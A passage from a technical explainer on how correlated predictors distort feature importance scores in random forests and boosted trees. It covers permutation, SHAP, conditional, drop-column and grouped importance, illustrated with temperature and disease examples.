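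Every final group in a tree must contain some training observations. A group that extends into an empty corner of the graph therefore also includes part of the band of observations, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the observations there. In some trees the group includes the low end of the band and in others the high end, depending on which predictor the tree used for its splits. Shuffling spreads the observations over the whole graph, so predictions in the empty corners strongly affect the score.

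### When both predictors have real effects

Extrapolation explains how a useless near-copy gains importance, but it does not fully explain why two correlated predictors with equal effects both score too high. Hooker and Mentch point out that such a pair has a stronger combined signal than two independent predictors with the same weights, so the trees split on the pair more often.

Bladen and colleagues give a simple illustration. Suppose the outcome is

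2A + 2B + 2C + 2D + noise,

where A and B are near-copies and C and D are independent. A linear regression estimates all four weights together and can find that they are equal. A tree considers one predictor at a time, so A looks as if it had a weight of about 4, and the first splits tend to use A or B, as in Scornet's model.

These additional splits make the forest more sensitive to A and B than to C and D. A tree predicts the average outcome of each final group, so its predictions for extreme values are usually too moderate. More splits on a predictor narrow the groups and reduce this effect. As a result, shuffling A or B changes the forest's predictions more than shuffling C or D does.

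Bladen and colleagues note that trees understate the importance of both A and B if the two are positively correlated but have opposite effects on the outcome.

### Hooker and Mentch's ten predictors

Hooker and Mentch tested the combined result with ten predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five had weights of 1, the sixth had no effect, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation they set to either 0 or 0.9. They used 2,000 observations per data set and averaged the rankings over 50 simulations.

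When all the predictors were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression produced the same ranking, with the five predictors with weights of 1 tied. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three, and often above x₉, although its weight was 1.2. The ranking from linear regression did not change.

The forests' results reflected a real difference in the data. With these weights, raising the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.9 also raises each one's correlation with the outcome from about 0.32 to 0.56, so each becomes a much better predictor on its own. But the effect of changing x₁ alone stays the same, so it would be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of effect sizes.

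Hooker and Mentch then reduced the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should have put them below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They varied the correlation and used samples of 100 to 5,000 observations. In small samples, even weak correlation made x₁ and x₂ rank above the three stronger predictors, especially by the out-of-bag score. With more data, the error disappeared for weak correlations and shrank for strong ones.

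*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-predictor simulation with different software. At a correlation of 0.9, the random forest again overstated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those it gave when the predictors were independent. The forest was also the least accurate model, explaining 85% of the variance in new data, compared with about 99% for the neural network and linear regression. The rise in scores is therefore well established for forests in this simulation, but for neural networks it seems to depend on how they are trained.

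### Temperature and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch also compared two rankings of predictors using real weather data. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals from Capital Bikeshare, the public bicycle system in Washington, D.C. One ranking used the standard out-of-bag score. For the other, they shuffled each predictor in turn and trained a new forest, which could use the remaining predictors instead, and then measured the loss of accuracy.

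Many predictors had similar positions in both rankings, but temperature ranked high by ordinary shuffling and low after retraining. Hooker and Mentch warn that an analyst using the out-of-bag ranking to select predictors might have kept temperature and dropped the year, possibly making later analyses worse.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) includes both the measured temperature and an obvious substitute for it, a "feeling" temperature, along with humidity, wind speed, month and season. The hourly file has 17 columns, three of which are rental counts. Removing the counts leaves 14, the number of predictors Hooker and Mentch used, so their forest almost certainly had both temperatures.

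This probably explains much of the disagreement. The original forest used the measured temperature heavily, so shuffling it caused large errors. Some of those errors came from impossible combinations, such as a freezing hour that feels like a summer afternoon. A retrained forest could use the "feeling" temperature instead, so it lost little accuracy. Its low rank for measured temperature does not mean cyclists ignore the weather, and neither ranking shows how much accuracy a model would lose if it had no information about temperature.

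### A bias or a useful signal?

Nicodemus and colleagues asked whether the raised scores are a mistake. They simulated 12 predictors. Four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent; three had weights of −5, −5 and −2, and five had no effect. The team generated 500 data sets of 2,000 observations and grew forests of 5,000 trees.

In a perfectly fitted linear model, predictors with weights of 5 and −5 would have the same permutation score, and the correlated predictor with no effect would score zero. But the predictor with no effect had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, compared with only −0.36 for the independent predictors with weights of −5. Like the noise predictors that Fröhlich and colleagues simulated, it was therefore a stronger candidate for a first split than the independent predictors.

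The size of the distortion depended on mtry, the number of candidate predictors at each split. With an mtry of 1, correlated predictors scored higher than independent ones with equally large weights, and the correlated predictor with no effect scored higher than its independent counterparts. With an mtry of 8, the ranking was closer to that of the true weights, but correlated predictors often still scored too high.

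A larger mtry gives the useless correlated predictor fewer chances to stand in for the others. When it is a candidate and mtry is 3, there is a 65% chance that neither of the two strongest correlated predictors is also a candidate. When mtry is 8, this chance falls to 11%.

Correlation alone raised the scores very little. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the weights to zero, the correlated predictors scored only about 0.014 higher than the independent ones. A group of temperature variables with clearly high scores is therefore evidence that something related to temperature predicts the outcome, even if some of the variables have no effect of their own.

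Nicodemus and colleagues argue that whether the raised scores count as a bias depends on the study's purpose. In genetics, neighbouring DNA markers are often correlated because people tend to inherit them together. If several neighbouring markers score highly, researchers can use those scores to find the region that contains the important variant, even though most of the markers have no effect. The same scores would mislead a researcher who wants to identify the exact variant.

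High scores for several temperature variables can help a forecaster who only needs to know that warmth helps predict disease. They are much less useful for deciding whether hot days or warm nights cause more disease, because a variable that closely tracks another can score high without having an effect of its own.

### What decides which effect is larger

In a linear regression without interactions, overlap can only lower a score, because the model's weights stay the same wherever it makes predictions. In Altmann's simulation with two correlated predictors out of four, linear regression gave all four similar scores at every level of correlation. Like the random forest, a support vector machine, which can fit curved relationships, ranked the correlated pair first when the correlation was above 0.5, but the effect was weaker.

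Adding interactions can make even a linear regression extrapolate badly. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one with products of pairs of predictors to house values in Boston. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible combinations of predictor values, the error rose by only 0.72. The restriction changed the random forest's scores much less. A tree predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas a regression with products can predict values far outside it.

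Stronger correlation makes both effects larger. It leaves less unique information in each temperature variable, which lowers the variable's score relative to its own correlation with the outcome. It also moves more shuffled rows away from the training data, which can raise the score. Sample size matters mainly for this second effect, as Hooker and Mentch's smaller samples showed. A study with 200 weeks of disease counts and temperatures correlated at 0.9 is therefore exposed to both effects.

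The ranking can also depend on how the software calculates the score. Suppose each tree in the running example used humidity and only one of the three temperatures, and a third of the trees used each temperature. Shuffling the maximum temperature would raise the error by 0.98 in the trees that use it and leave the error unchanged in the others. The out-of-bag formula averages these increases over all the trees, which gives the maximum a score of 0.33, slightly above humidity's 0.32.

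If the software instead averaged the trees' predictions before calculating the error, the unaffected trees would offset much of the increase in error. The maximum would then score only 0.13, while humidity would still score 0.32. Real trees usually use more than one temperature, which narrows the gap, but the out-of-bag score can still be higher for near-copies. This may be one reason Hooker and Mentch found the largest overstatement with out-of-bag scores in small samples, where trees have fewer splits and so fewer chances to use both predictors.

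## Boosted trees and Shapley rankings

Each tree in a random forest is fitted to the original disease counts, so its splits on maximum or average temperature don't depend on the other trees. Boosting instead fits each new tree to the residuals, the part of the counts that earlier trees have not explained, so the first trees affect which temperature is useful in later ones.

### How an early near-tie carries forward

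In the earlier example of 200 weeks, half had 10 cases and half had 30. A split at a maximum temperature of 32 °C puts 90 high-count weeks among the 100 hot ones, and a split at an average temperature of 27 °C puts 89 there. Suppose every boosted tree makes one of these two splits and the learning rate is 0.1, so each tree applies a tenth of the correction it finds.

Weeks classed as hot by maximum temperature have a mean of 28 cases, 8 above the overall mean, and the cool weeks are 8 below it. When weeks are classed by average temperature, the gap is 7.8. The first tree therefore splits on the maximum, raising its predictions by 0.8 cases for hot weeks and lowering them by 0.8 for cool weeks. This shrinks the gap for the average by almost as much as the gap for the maximum, because the two splits agree on 194 of the 200 weeks. The remaining gaps are 7.2 for the maximum and 7.05 for the average,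 so the second tree also splits on the maximum. The seventh tree is the first to split on the average.

If training stopped after six trees, the model would not use the average temperature at all. If it continued until there was nothing left to correct, the model would add or subtract 5.7 cases for the maximum temperature and 2.4 for the average. A one-week lead therefore gives the maximum more than twice the effect of the average, and a one-week lead for the average would reverse the numbers. In a forest, resampling would reverse such a small lead in many of the trees, so both temperatures would get substantial credit.

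The documentation of XGBoost, a popular boosting program, describes the extreme case of two identical predictors. It says that a random forest splits the importance between them while boosting puts all of it on one, but adds that reality is "not always that simple".

Whether boosting concentrates importance on one of several correlated predictors more than a random forest does depends partly on the forest's mtry, the number of predictors it considers at each split. *Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026) used both methods to predict which parts of simulated galaxies had stopped forming stars, from strongly correlated properties such as black hole mass and stellar mass. For galaxies at the centre of their group, black hole mass received 75% of the importance in the random forest and only 51% in XGBoost, but this forest considered every predictor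 at every split, the setting in which masking is strongest. XGBoost's scores also tended to vary more between runs.

### From Shapley values to a ranking

Many studies rank the predictors of a boosted model by SHAP values, which are an application of the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the definition as

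φᵢ = (1/M!) × sum over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where M is the number of members, S is the set of members who come before i in a given order, and v is what a set achieves. In a prediction model, the members are the predictors and v is the prediction based on some of them.

Suppose a model predicts 20 cases in an average week and 30 in one warm week. Given only that week's minimum temperature, it would predict 28, and given only the average temperature, it would predict 26. The minimum temperature adds 8 cases if it comes first and 30 − 26 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 6. The average temperature adds 6 or 2, so its Shapley value is 4. The two values add up to 10, the difference between the predictions for the warm week and an average week.

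The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of predictors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, an exact method that makes the calculation practical for tree ensembles and is now part of the SHAP software.

These values explain one prediction at a time, so to rank predictors, analysts usually take the mean absolute SHAP value of each one over many weeks. Weekly values of +6, −5 and +1 give a score of (6 + 5 + 1)/3 = 4. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative weeks from cancelling, but the score then doesn't show whether warmth raises or lowers the prediction. The score also measures how much a predictor changes the predictions, whether or not those changes make them more accurate, so a predictor that the model uses to fit noise can rank high.

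### First-mover bias

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that boosting keeps favouring whichever correlated predictor it happens to select first, and that this makes SHAP rankings unstable.

Their simplest derivation supports only part of this. Suppose the outcome is A plus noise, and B is correlated with A at ρ. After a first step on A, the gain from using A again is 1/ρ² times the gain from using B, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. But A is the real cause here, so preferring it is correct. When A and B contribute equally, the same simple form of boosting alternates between them, and neither accumulates an advantage. Caraker and colleagues suggest that threshold splits, deeper trees and random restrictions on the available predictors break this alternation in practice. The evidence for a bias therefore comes mainly from their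 experiments.

They simulated 5,000 observations of 50 predictors, in ten groups of five. Predictors within a group were correlated and had equal effects, but effects differed between groups. They repeated this 50 times at each level of correlation. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the rankings from different repetitions, where 1 means identical rankings. The table compares the best of 30 tuned XGBoost models, a single model with about 15,000 trees, and DASH, their proposed remedy.

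| Correlation within groups | Prediction error, tuned model | Stability, tuned model | Stability, very large model | Stability, DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.611 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.613 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.610 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.977 |

The declines look small because most of each ranking concerns the order of the groups, which is easy to get right. The very large model is weaker evidence than it seems because sequential training is not its only problem. It was the least stable model even without correlation, and its prediction error was higher than the tuned model's (0.77 against 0.61).

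A more direct test varied only the number of trees. At a correlation of 0.9, the top predictor's share of its group's importance grew steadily as a single model added trees, but stayed flat when the researchers averaged the scores of separately trained models with the same total number of trees.

The instability was far greater in a data set on breast tumours, where 21 pairs of predictors have correlations above 0.9 because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. The researchers retrained the models on the same data each time, and the tuned model had a stability of 0.376.

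The size of the bias is less clear. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a formula in which the first-selected predictor gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as its near-copy, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their XGBoost runs, the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. With the deepest trees, it was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of the imbalance in those trees came from something other than correlation.

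### DASH: averaging the explanations

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree can use only 10–50% of the predictors, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. DASH discards models that predict clearly worse than the best one, then selects up to 30 that use the predictors as differently as possible (about 12 in the simulations). It averages their SHAP values and reports how much the values for each predictor vary between models, without changing the model that makes the forecasts.

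On the tumour data, DASH raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925. Averaging 30 models that differed only in their random seeds reached 0.862, and an ordinary random forest reached 0.922. In the simulations above, averaging over seeds worked as well as DASH, so having several independent models mattered more than how DASH selected them. DASH's selection helped more when the outcome depended on curved relationships and interactions. At a correlation of 0.9, stability in that case was 0.811 for the tuned model, 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.887 for DASH.

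A stable ranking can still be wrong. Caraker and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depended on one predictor but not on its correlated proxy. At a correlation of 0.9, the proxy received 6.8% of the credit from the tuned model and 8.9% from DASH. At 0.95, its share under DASH was 17%. Averaging spreads credit across a correlated group even when some members have no effect. In their main simulations, the researchers measured accuracy against equal sharing within groups, which they acknowledge favours their method.

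*The Attribution Impossibility* explains why some compromise is unavoidable. Suppose two equally good models rank minimum and average temperature in opposite orders. Any single ranking that puts one above the other must contradict one of the models. To avoid this, the ranking must either change with the model or leave the pair tied. DASH takes the second option, since its scores for interchangeable predictors converge. For one pair of near-duplicates in the tumour data, two retrained models ordered them differently 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

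### Do boosted trees "handle" correlated predictors?

XGBoost's guide describes decision trees, including boosted ones, as "very robust" to correlated predictors and concludes that analysts don't need to do anything about the correlation. A study of dengue in Thailand makes a similar claim to justify its choice of method.

The claim is largely true for predictive accuracy. In the table above, the tuned model's error was 0.611 with uncorrelated predictors and 0.610 at a correlation of 0.95. But over the same range its rankings became less stable, and the typical spread of its scores within a group of equally influential predictors rose from 16% to 24% of the group's mean.

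This problem cannot be detected from how well a model predicts. In a closing note on random forests, the XGBoost guide leaves it to readers to search for predictors correlated with the one that ranked high.

### Filling in the missing temperature

Calculating a Shapley value requires predictions based on only some of the predictors, but a trained model needs all of them, so the software must fill in the missing values. There are two main ways to do this. The independent version (also called marginal or interventional) draws the missing values from the whole data set, regardless of the known ones. The conditional (or observational) version accounts for correlation by drawing only values that are plausible given the known ones.

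Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that uses only one of two identical predictors. Suppose half the weeks are hot, and the minimum temperature is always high when the maximum is. The model predicts 40 cases if the maximum is high and 10 if it is low. Its average prediction is 25, so in a hot week there are 15 extra cases to explain.

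- In the independent version, the minimum reveals nothing about the maximum. The maximum gets all 15 cases and the minimum gets zero.
- In the correlation-respecting version, a high minimum implies a high maximum, so either temperature alone raises the prediction to 40. Each adds 15 cases if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 7.5.

The second version gives half the credit to a temperature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, but the correlation-respecting version still gave it credit.

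Janzing and colleagues consider this a flaw and recommend the independent version. But like ordinary shuffling, that version can combine a summer maximum with a winter minimum, and the explanation then depends on how the model extrapolates.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, the independent version better identified which of an applicant's details to change to lower the predicted risk. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. The correlation-respecting version found more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to those the model had left out.

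Software settings often determine which version of Shapley values an analyst gets. According to its documentation, SHAP uses the independent version for trees if the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise it follows the branches of each tree and weights them by how many training observations took each path. With highly correlated predictors, this second method gives larger values to those that a tree uses in later splits, according to *a model explanation framework aligning shapley contributions and permutation feature importance*. Two analysts can therefore unintentionally get different rankings from the same model if only one supplies background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper state which version it used.

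Conditional Shapley values, which account for correlations between predictors, are also harder to calculate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution of the missing predictors given the known ones is usually unknown, so the software must estimate it. Errors in that estimate carry over into the ranking. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two current packages offer no confidence intervals with established guarantees for these scores.

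### The running example

The running example has two formulas with nearly identical predictions. One gives each temperature a weight of 0.25, and the other gives a single temperature, here the minimum, a weight of 0.7. Humidity has a weight of 0.4 in both. For a weighted sum, the independent SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the predictor's distance from its mean. If the predictors are normally distributed, this distance averages 0.80. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP values.

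| Formula and SHAP version | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Equal weights, correlation-respecting | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Minimum only, independent | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Minimum only, correlation-respecting | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

In the independent version, minimum temperature ranks either first by a wide margin or below humidity, depending on which formula the algorithm happened to find. The scores that account for correlation change much less, but they rank humidity first in both cases, even though the temperatures together explain three times as much of the variance as humidity does.

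A Shapley calculation can also divide the explained variance itself, with v as the share of variance that a set of predictors explains. The first temperature added explains 0.490, the second a further 0.026 and the third 0.009. Each temperature comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets (0.490 + 0.026 + 0.009)/3 = 0.175. Humidity adds 0.16 regardless of when it is added, so it gets 0.16. The temperatures now rank first, as they did by impurity importance, and again by only 0.015.

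The shares are equal because the Shapley rule averages over every order. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) describes a variant that allows only orders consistent with an assumed causal sequence. If an analyst assumed that the minimum came first, then the maximum, then the average, the shares would be 0.490, 0.026 and 0.009. The total would be the same, but humidity would rank second. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that how to treat shared information depends on the goal. Someone choosing which instruments to buy should count it as redundant, while someone describing which measurements carry the signal may want to credit all of them. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a redundant predictor can still score well under the usual Shapley rule. An average temperature calculated from the maximum and minimum would be an example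 of a redundant predictor.

Equal shares also do not show that the three temperatures have equal effects on the disease. The correlations in the running example could arise because each temperature has its own effect, with a weight of 0.25. They could also arise because the temperatures have no effects of their own and are imperfect measurements of a single underlying warmth that drives the disease. Each temperature gets a share of 0.175 in both cases, because the calculation uses only the correlations.

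## Conditional, drop-column and grouped importance

How much minimum temperature matters depends on which other predictors the model has. In the running example, it explains 49% of the outcome's variance by itself but adds less than 1% to a model that already has the other two temperatures. Impurity, permutation and Shapley scores combine these two quantities into one number. Conditional and drop-column importance instead measure what a predictor adds to all the others, and grouped importance measures what several predictors provide together.

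### Shuffling only among similar weeks

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) traced the high scores of correlated predictors to two causes. They simulated twelve predictors, four of them correlated at 0.9, and Nicodemus and colleagues later reused this design.

One cause was that a growing tree can select near-copies of strong predictors for its early splits. When several candidate predictors were available for the first split, the forests used the correlated predictors with weights of 2 and 0 more often than the independent predictors with weights of −5. This difference was much smaller across all splits, because later splits divide observations that earlier splits have already separated.

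The other cause was the shuffling, which breaks a predictor's link with the other predictors as well as with the outcome. Breaking either link can produce a positive score, but the analyst cares only about the link with the outcome.

Strobl and colleagues illustrate conditional importance with hospitals. Hospitals that take sicker patients have more surgical complications and more deaths, so the two are correlated, but the correlation disappears among equally ill patients. Similarly, shuffling minimum temperature only among weeks with similar maximum temperatures shows whether warm nights help predict disease at a given daytime temperature.

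Their algorithm scores a predictor X as follows:

1. Calculate each tree's error on its out-of-bag data.
2. Choose the other predictors to hold roughly constant. In the simulation, these were all the predictors with a correlation of at least 0.2 with X.
3. Find every threshold at which the tree splits on those predictors, and use the thresholds to divide the data into cells.
4. Shuffle X within each cell and calculate the error again.
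5. Average the rise in error over all the trees.

In the earlier example of 200 weeks, shuffling maximum temperature raises the mean squared error by about 66 with ordinary shuffling but only about 8 with conditional shuffling. The tree splits at a maximum of 32 °C and then at an average of 27 °C, and the two thresholds classify only six weeks differently. Ordinary shuffling moves about half of the weeks to the wrong side of 32 °C. Conditional shuffling treats the 100 weeks with an average above 27 °C separately from the 100 below. Of the 100 warmer weeks, 97 also have a maximum above 32 °C, so nearly every week receives a value from the same side of the threshold as its own.

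In the simulation, Strobl and colleagues compared the scores over 500 data sets. The correlated predictors with weights of 5 had almost the same conditional scores as the independent predictors with weights of −5. The correlated predictors with weights of 2 and 0 scored lower than before, though still higher than their independent counterparts. They concluded that conditional scores reflect the true weights better.

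However, that near-equality is doubtful evidence that the method worked. Each of the four correlated predictors shares 87% of its variance with the other three. A shuffle that held those three constant could change the predictor only slightly, so its score should be only about 13% of the score of an equally weighted independent predictor. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other three constant. A cell containing every week with a maximum between 25 and 30 °C still mixes the cooler nights that go with 25 °C and the warmer ones that go with 30 °C.

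Conditional shuffling reordered a few predictors on real data. Strobl and colleagues used 104 chemical properties to predict whether each of 310 amino acid sequences would bind. In the ordinary ranking, two properties correlated with influential predictors placed 8th and 9th, while a third, correlated only with uninformative predictors, placed 11th. Under conditional shuffling, the third property rose to 7th, ahead of the other two.

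### From marginal to partial importance

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, argue that no score is correct for every purpose. They distinguish marginal importance, which ignores all other predictors, from partial importance, which is what a predictor contributes beyond the others. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two new screening tests for a disease. If it will use the new test alone, it should choose the one more strongly associated with the disease, a marginal comparison. If it will use the new test alongside an established one, it should choose the one that adds more to the established test, a partial comparison.

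Their version of conditional importance has a threshold, s, that moves the score between these two meanings. The software tests each pair of predictors for an association and calculates a p-value, the probability that unrelated predictors would show an association at least as strong. When it shuffles one predictor, it holds the other constant if 1 − p is greater than s. If s is 1, it holds nothing constant, which gives ordinary permutation importance, and if s is 0, it holds all the other predictors constant.

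The original software used a default of 0.2. At that setting, two unrelated predictors have an 80% chance of being judged related, so the software often held predictors constant unnecessarily. Debeer and Strobl raised the default to 0.95, which reduces the chance to 5%. They also replaced the old test, which could miss a U-shaped relationship between two continuous predictors. The new test checks, separately for each tree, whether the groups formed by that tree's thresholds are related. On the amino acid data, the new software was more than ten times as fast as the original.

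In Debeer and Strobl's simulations, the threshold did not affect the pattern of scores when the predictors were independent. When predictors were correlated, the pattern changed most at thresholds close to 1, and lowering the threshold below 0.8 only made all the scores smaller. They therefore advise against values below 0.8 and recommend comparing several thresholds, including 1.

The choice of threshold makes little difference for near-copies such as the three temperatures. With a correlation of 0.9 and 200 weeks of data, the p-value is practically zero, so the method holds the other temperatures constant at almost any threshold below 1. The choice matters more for moderately related predictors, such as temperature and rain. A larger sample also gives weak associations smaller p-values, so the same threshold can produce a more partial score from twenty years of data than from four.

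### Retraining without a predictor

Drop-column importance is the rise in error when the analyst removes a predictor and retrains the model. It avoids the impossible combinations of weather values that shuffling creates, but it requires an extra round of training for each predictor.

The table shows the loss of explained variance in the running example, for models with one to four temperatures.

| Temperatures in the model | Loss from dropping one temperature | Loss from dropping humidity | Loss from dropping all temperatures |
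|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.16 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.530 |

Dropping one temperature and shuffling it conditionally look like different procedures, but Hooker and Mentch proved that they give nearly the same information in linear regression:

- Drop-column score = weight² × the variance of the predictor that the others cannot predict.
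- Conditional permutation score = 2 × the drop-column score.

With three temperatures, each has a weight of 0.25 and 0.147 of its variance left unexplained by the other two. The drop-column score is therefore 0.25² × 0.147 = 0.009. The conditional score is twice that, 0.018, for the same reason that the factor of 2 appears in ordinary shuffling.

Du and colleagues show that the relationship also holds for curved effects and interactions, provided the analyst measures squared error and the models capture how the outcome truly depends on the predictors. Both scores then depend on how much the prediction still varies when every other predictor is fixed. With other measures of error, the two scores can differ.

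Hooker and Mentch checked this in their ten-predictor simulation, using data sets of 200 observations. Raising the correlation between x₁ and x₂ to 0.9 lowered the ranks of both under conditional shuffling and under retraining, whether the model was a random forest, a neural network or a linear regression. Ordinary shuffling had raised their ranks in the forests and neural networks. Hooker and Mentch also tested a hybrid method that shuffles a predictor and then retrains the model. This keeps the number of columns the same, so the original and retrained models are equally complex and easier to compare.

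The two scores can differ when a model does not use the predictors in the best way. One example is the formula that gives minimum temperature a weight of 0.7 and ignores the other two temperatures. If the analyst drops the minimum and retrains, the algorithm can give the same weight to the maximum and predict just as well, so the drop-column score is zero. Conditional shuffling leaves the formula unchanged, and the error rises by about 0.05. Conditional shuffling is therefore better for examining a particular model, while retraining is better for finding out whether a forecaster could do without a measurement.

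### Why near-zero scores can hide a strong predictor

The three temperatures each have a drop-column score of 0.009, which adds up to less than 0.03, although together they explain 0.525. Each score is low because the other two temperatures can replace the missing one. Humidity, with a score of 0.16, appears to matter about seventeen times as much as any temperature only because the model has no substitute for it.

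The problem is worse when the average is calculated from the maximum and minimum, as the WMO guide recommends. Any two of the three temperatures then determine the third exactly. With unlimited data, all three would have drop-column and conditional scores of zero, even if temperature were the only thing that affected the disease.

A score of zero is still useful for deciding what to measure, because it correctly shows that a forecaster could stop recording one of the three temperatures. But it justifies removing only one, because each removal makes the remaining temperatures harder to replace. In the running example, the first removal lowers the explained variance by 0.009, the second by 0.026 and the last by 0.490. An analyst who deleted every predictor with a score below 0.01 at once would lose more than three quarters of the model's explained variance.

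### Scoring the temperatures as a group

Hooker and Mentch think the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle correlated predictors together and then retrain the model. In the running example, removing all three temperatures reduces the explained variance from 0.685 to 0.160, a loss of 0.525. This loss cannot be calculated from the single-predictor scores.

Shuffling the three temperatures together is quicker than removing them because it doesn't require retraining the model, and it keeps each week's minimum below its maximum. The resulting score is 1.05, twice the loss from removing them. By either method, temperature is more than three times as important as humidity.

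The analyst has to decide which predictors belong in a group. The groups can follow the subject matter, for example by putting all temperatures and their lagged values together. If a model uses temperature, wind and moisture at many heights, the analyst could group them by variable, to compare temperature with wind, or by height, to compare the lower atmosphere with the upper. The analyst can also group predictors whose correlation exceeds some cutoff, but small changes in the data may then change the groups.

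It is safer to choose the groups before looking at any scores, because an analyst could make almost any group look important by enlarging it. In a well-fitted model, adding a predictor to a group cannot reduce the performance lost when the whole group is removed. A group score also doesn't show which members of the group matter.

Grouping works well in the running example because humidity is unrelated to temperature. Suppose humidity has a correlation of 0.5 with each temperature, while the other correlations stay the same. The full model then explains 0.526 of the variance. Removing humidity lowers this by only 0.001, and removing the temperatures lowers it by 0.366. The remaining 0.159 comes from information that both groups contain, so neither group's importance includes it. Joint shuffling has a different problem here, since it can pair the temperatures of a dry week with the humidity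 of a wet one.

### Replacing the temperatures with average and range

An analyst can also remove most of the overlap before training by replacing the three temperatures with their mean and the daily range. In the running example, the mean explains the full 0.525 and the range explains nothing. With these columns, every score discussed so far would rank the mean well above humidity.

The replacement is more informative when the maximum and minimum temperatures relate differently to the disease. Suppose a model uses only these two temperatures, which have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome has a correlation of 0.75 with the maximum and 0.65 with the minimum. Together they explain 0.566 of the variance. Dropping the maximum lowers this share by 0.143 and dropping the minimum lowers it by 0.003, so it looks as if only hot days matter.

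If the analyst uses their average and the daily range instead, a linear regression makes exactly the same predictions. But dropping the average lowers accuracy by 0.516, and dropping the range lowers it by 0.050. General warmth accounts for most of the accuracy, and at a given average temperature, weeks with a wider daily range have somewhat more disease. Since clear skies widen the range, an epidemiologist might then look at sunshine or cloud cover, which the first pair of scores would not have suggested.

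For trees, the replacement can also change the predictions. Each split uses only one column, so a tree with a range column can separate wide-range days from narrow-range days in a single split. With only the maximum and minimum, it needs many small splits to approximate the same division.

The average and range are still correlated when the maximum and minimum have unequal variances. In the town described earlier, where the standard deviations were 8 °C and 7 °C, that correlation would be 0.29, which is still much easier to work with than the 0.9 between the maximum and minimum.

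### Why the order of decorrelation matters

A more general approach goes through the predictors in order and subtracts from each the part that the earlier ones can predict. The resulting columns are uncorrelated, but the scores depend on the order, as they do when Shapley values are computed in a fixed order. An analyst could make any of the three temperatures look dominant by putting it first.

Gerstorfer, Krieg and Hahn-Klimroth (2023), in *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends*, avoid this choice by always placing the predictor of interest last and averaging over the possible orders of the others. They train a random forest on the decorrelated columns and take the impurity score of the last column. To account for how well the original predictor works alone, they multiply this score by the correlation between the outcome and the predictions of a forest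 that uses only that predictor. They then rescale the scores to add up to 1.

This treats the three temperatures equally, but it leaves each with only the information that the other two lack. In the running example, well-fitted forests would give humidity 77% of the total importance and each temperature less than 8%. Multiplying each score by the predictor's strength alone helps the temperatures a little, since their factor is 0.7 and humidity's is 0.4, but cannot make up for starting scores of 0.009 for each temperature and 0.16 for humidity.

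### Weighting the data during training

The remedies so far change the score or the columns. The local sample weighting proposed by Fröhlich and colleagues changes how the forest chooses its splits. Before it evaluates a split on a predictor, the algorithm weights the observations so that this predictor is no longer correlated with the others. An observation's weight is

how common the predictor's value is overall ÷ how common it is among observations with the same values of the other predictors.

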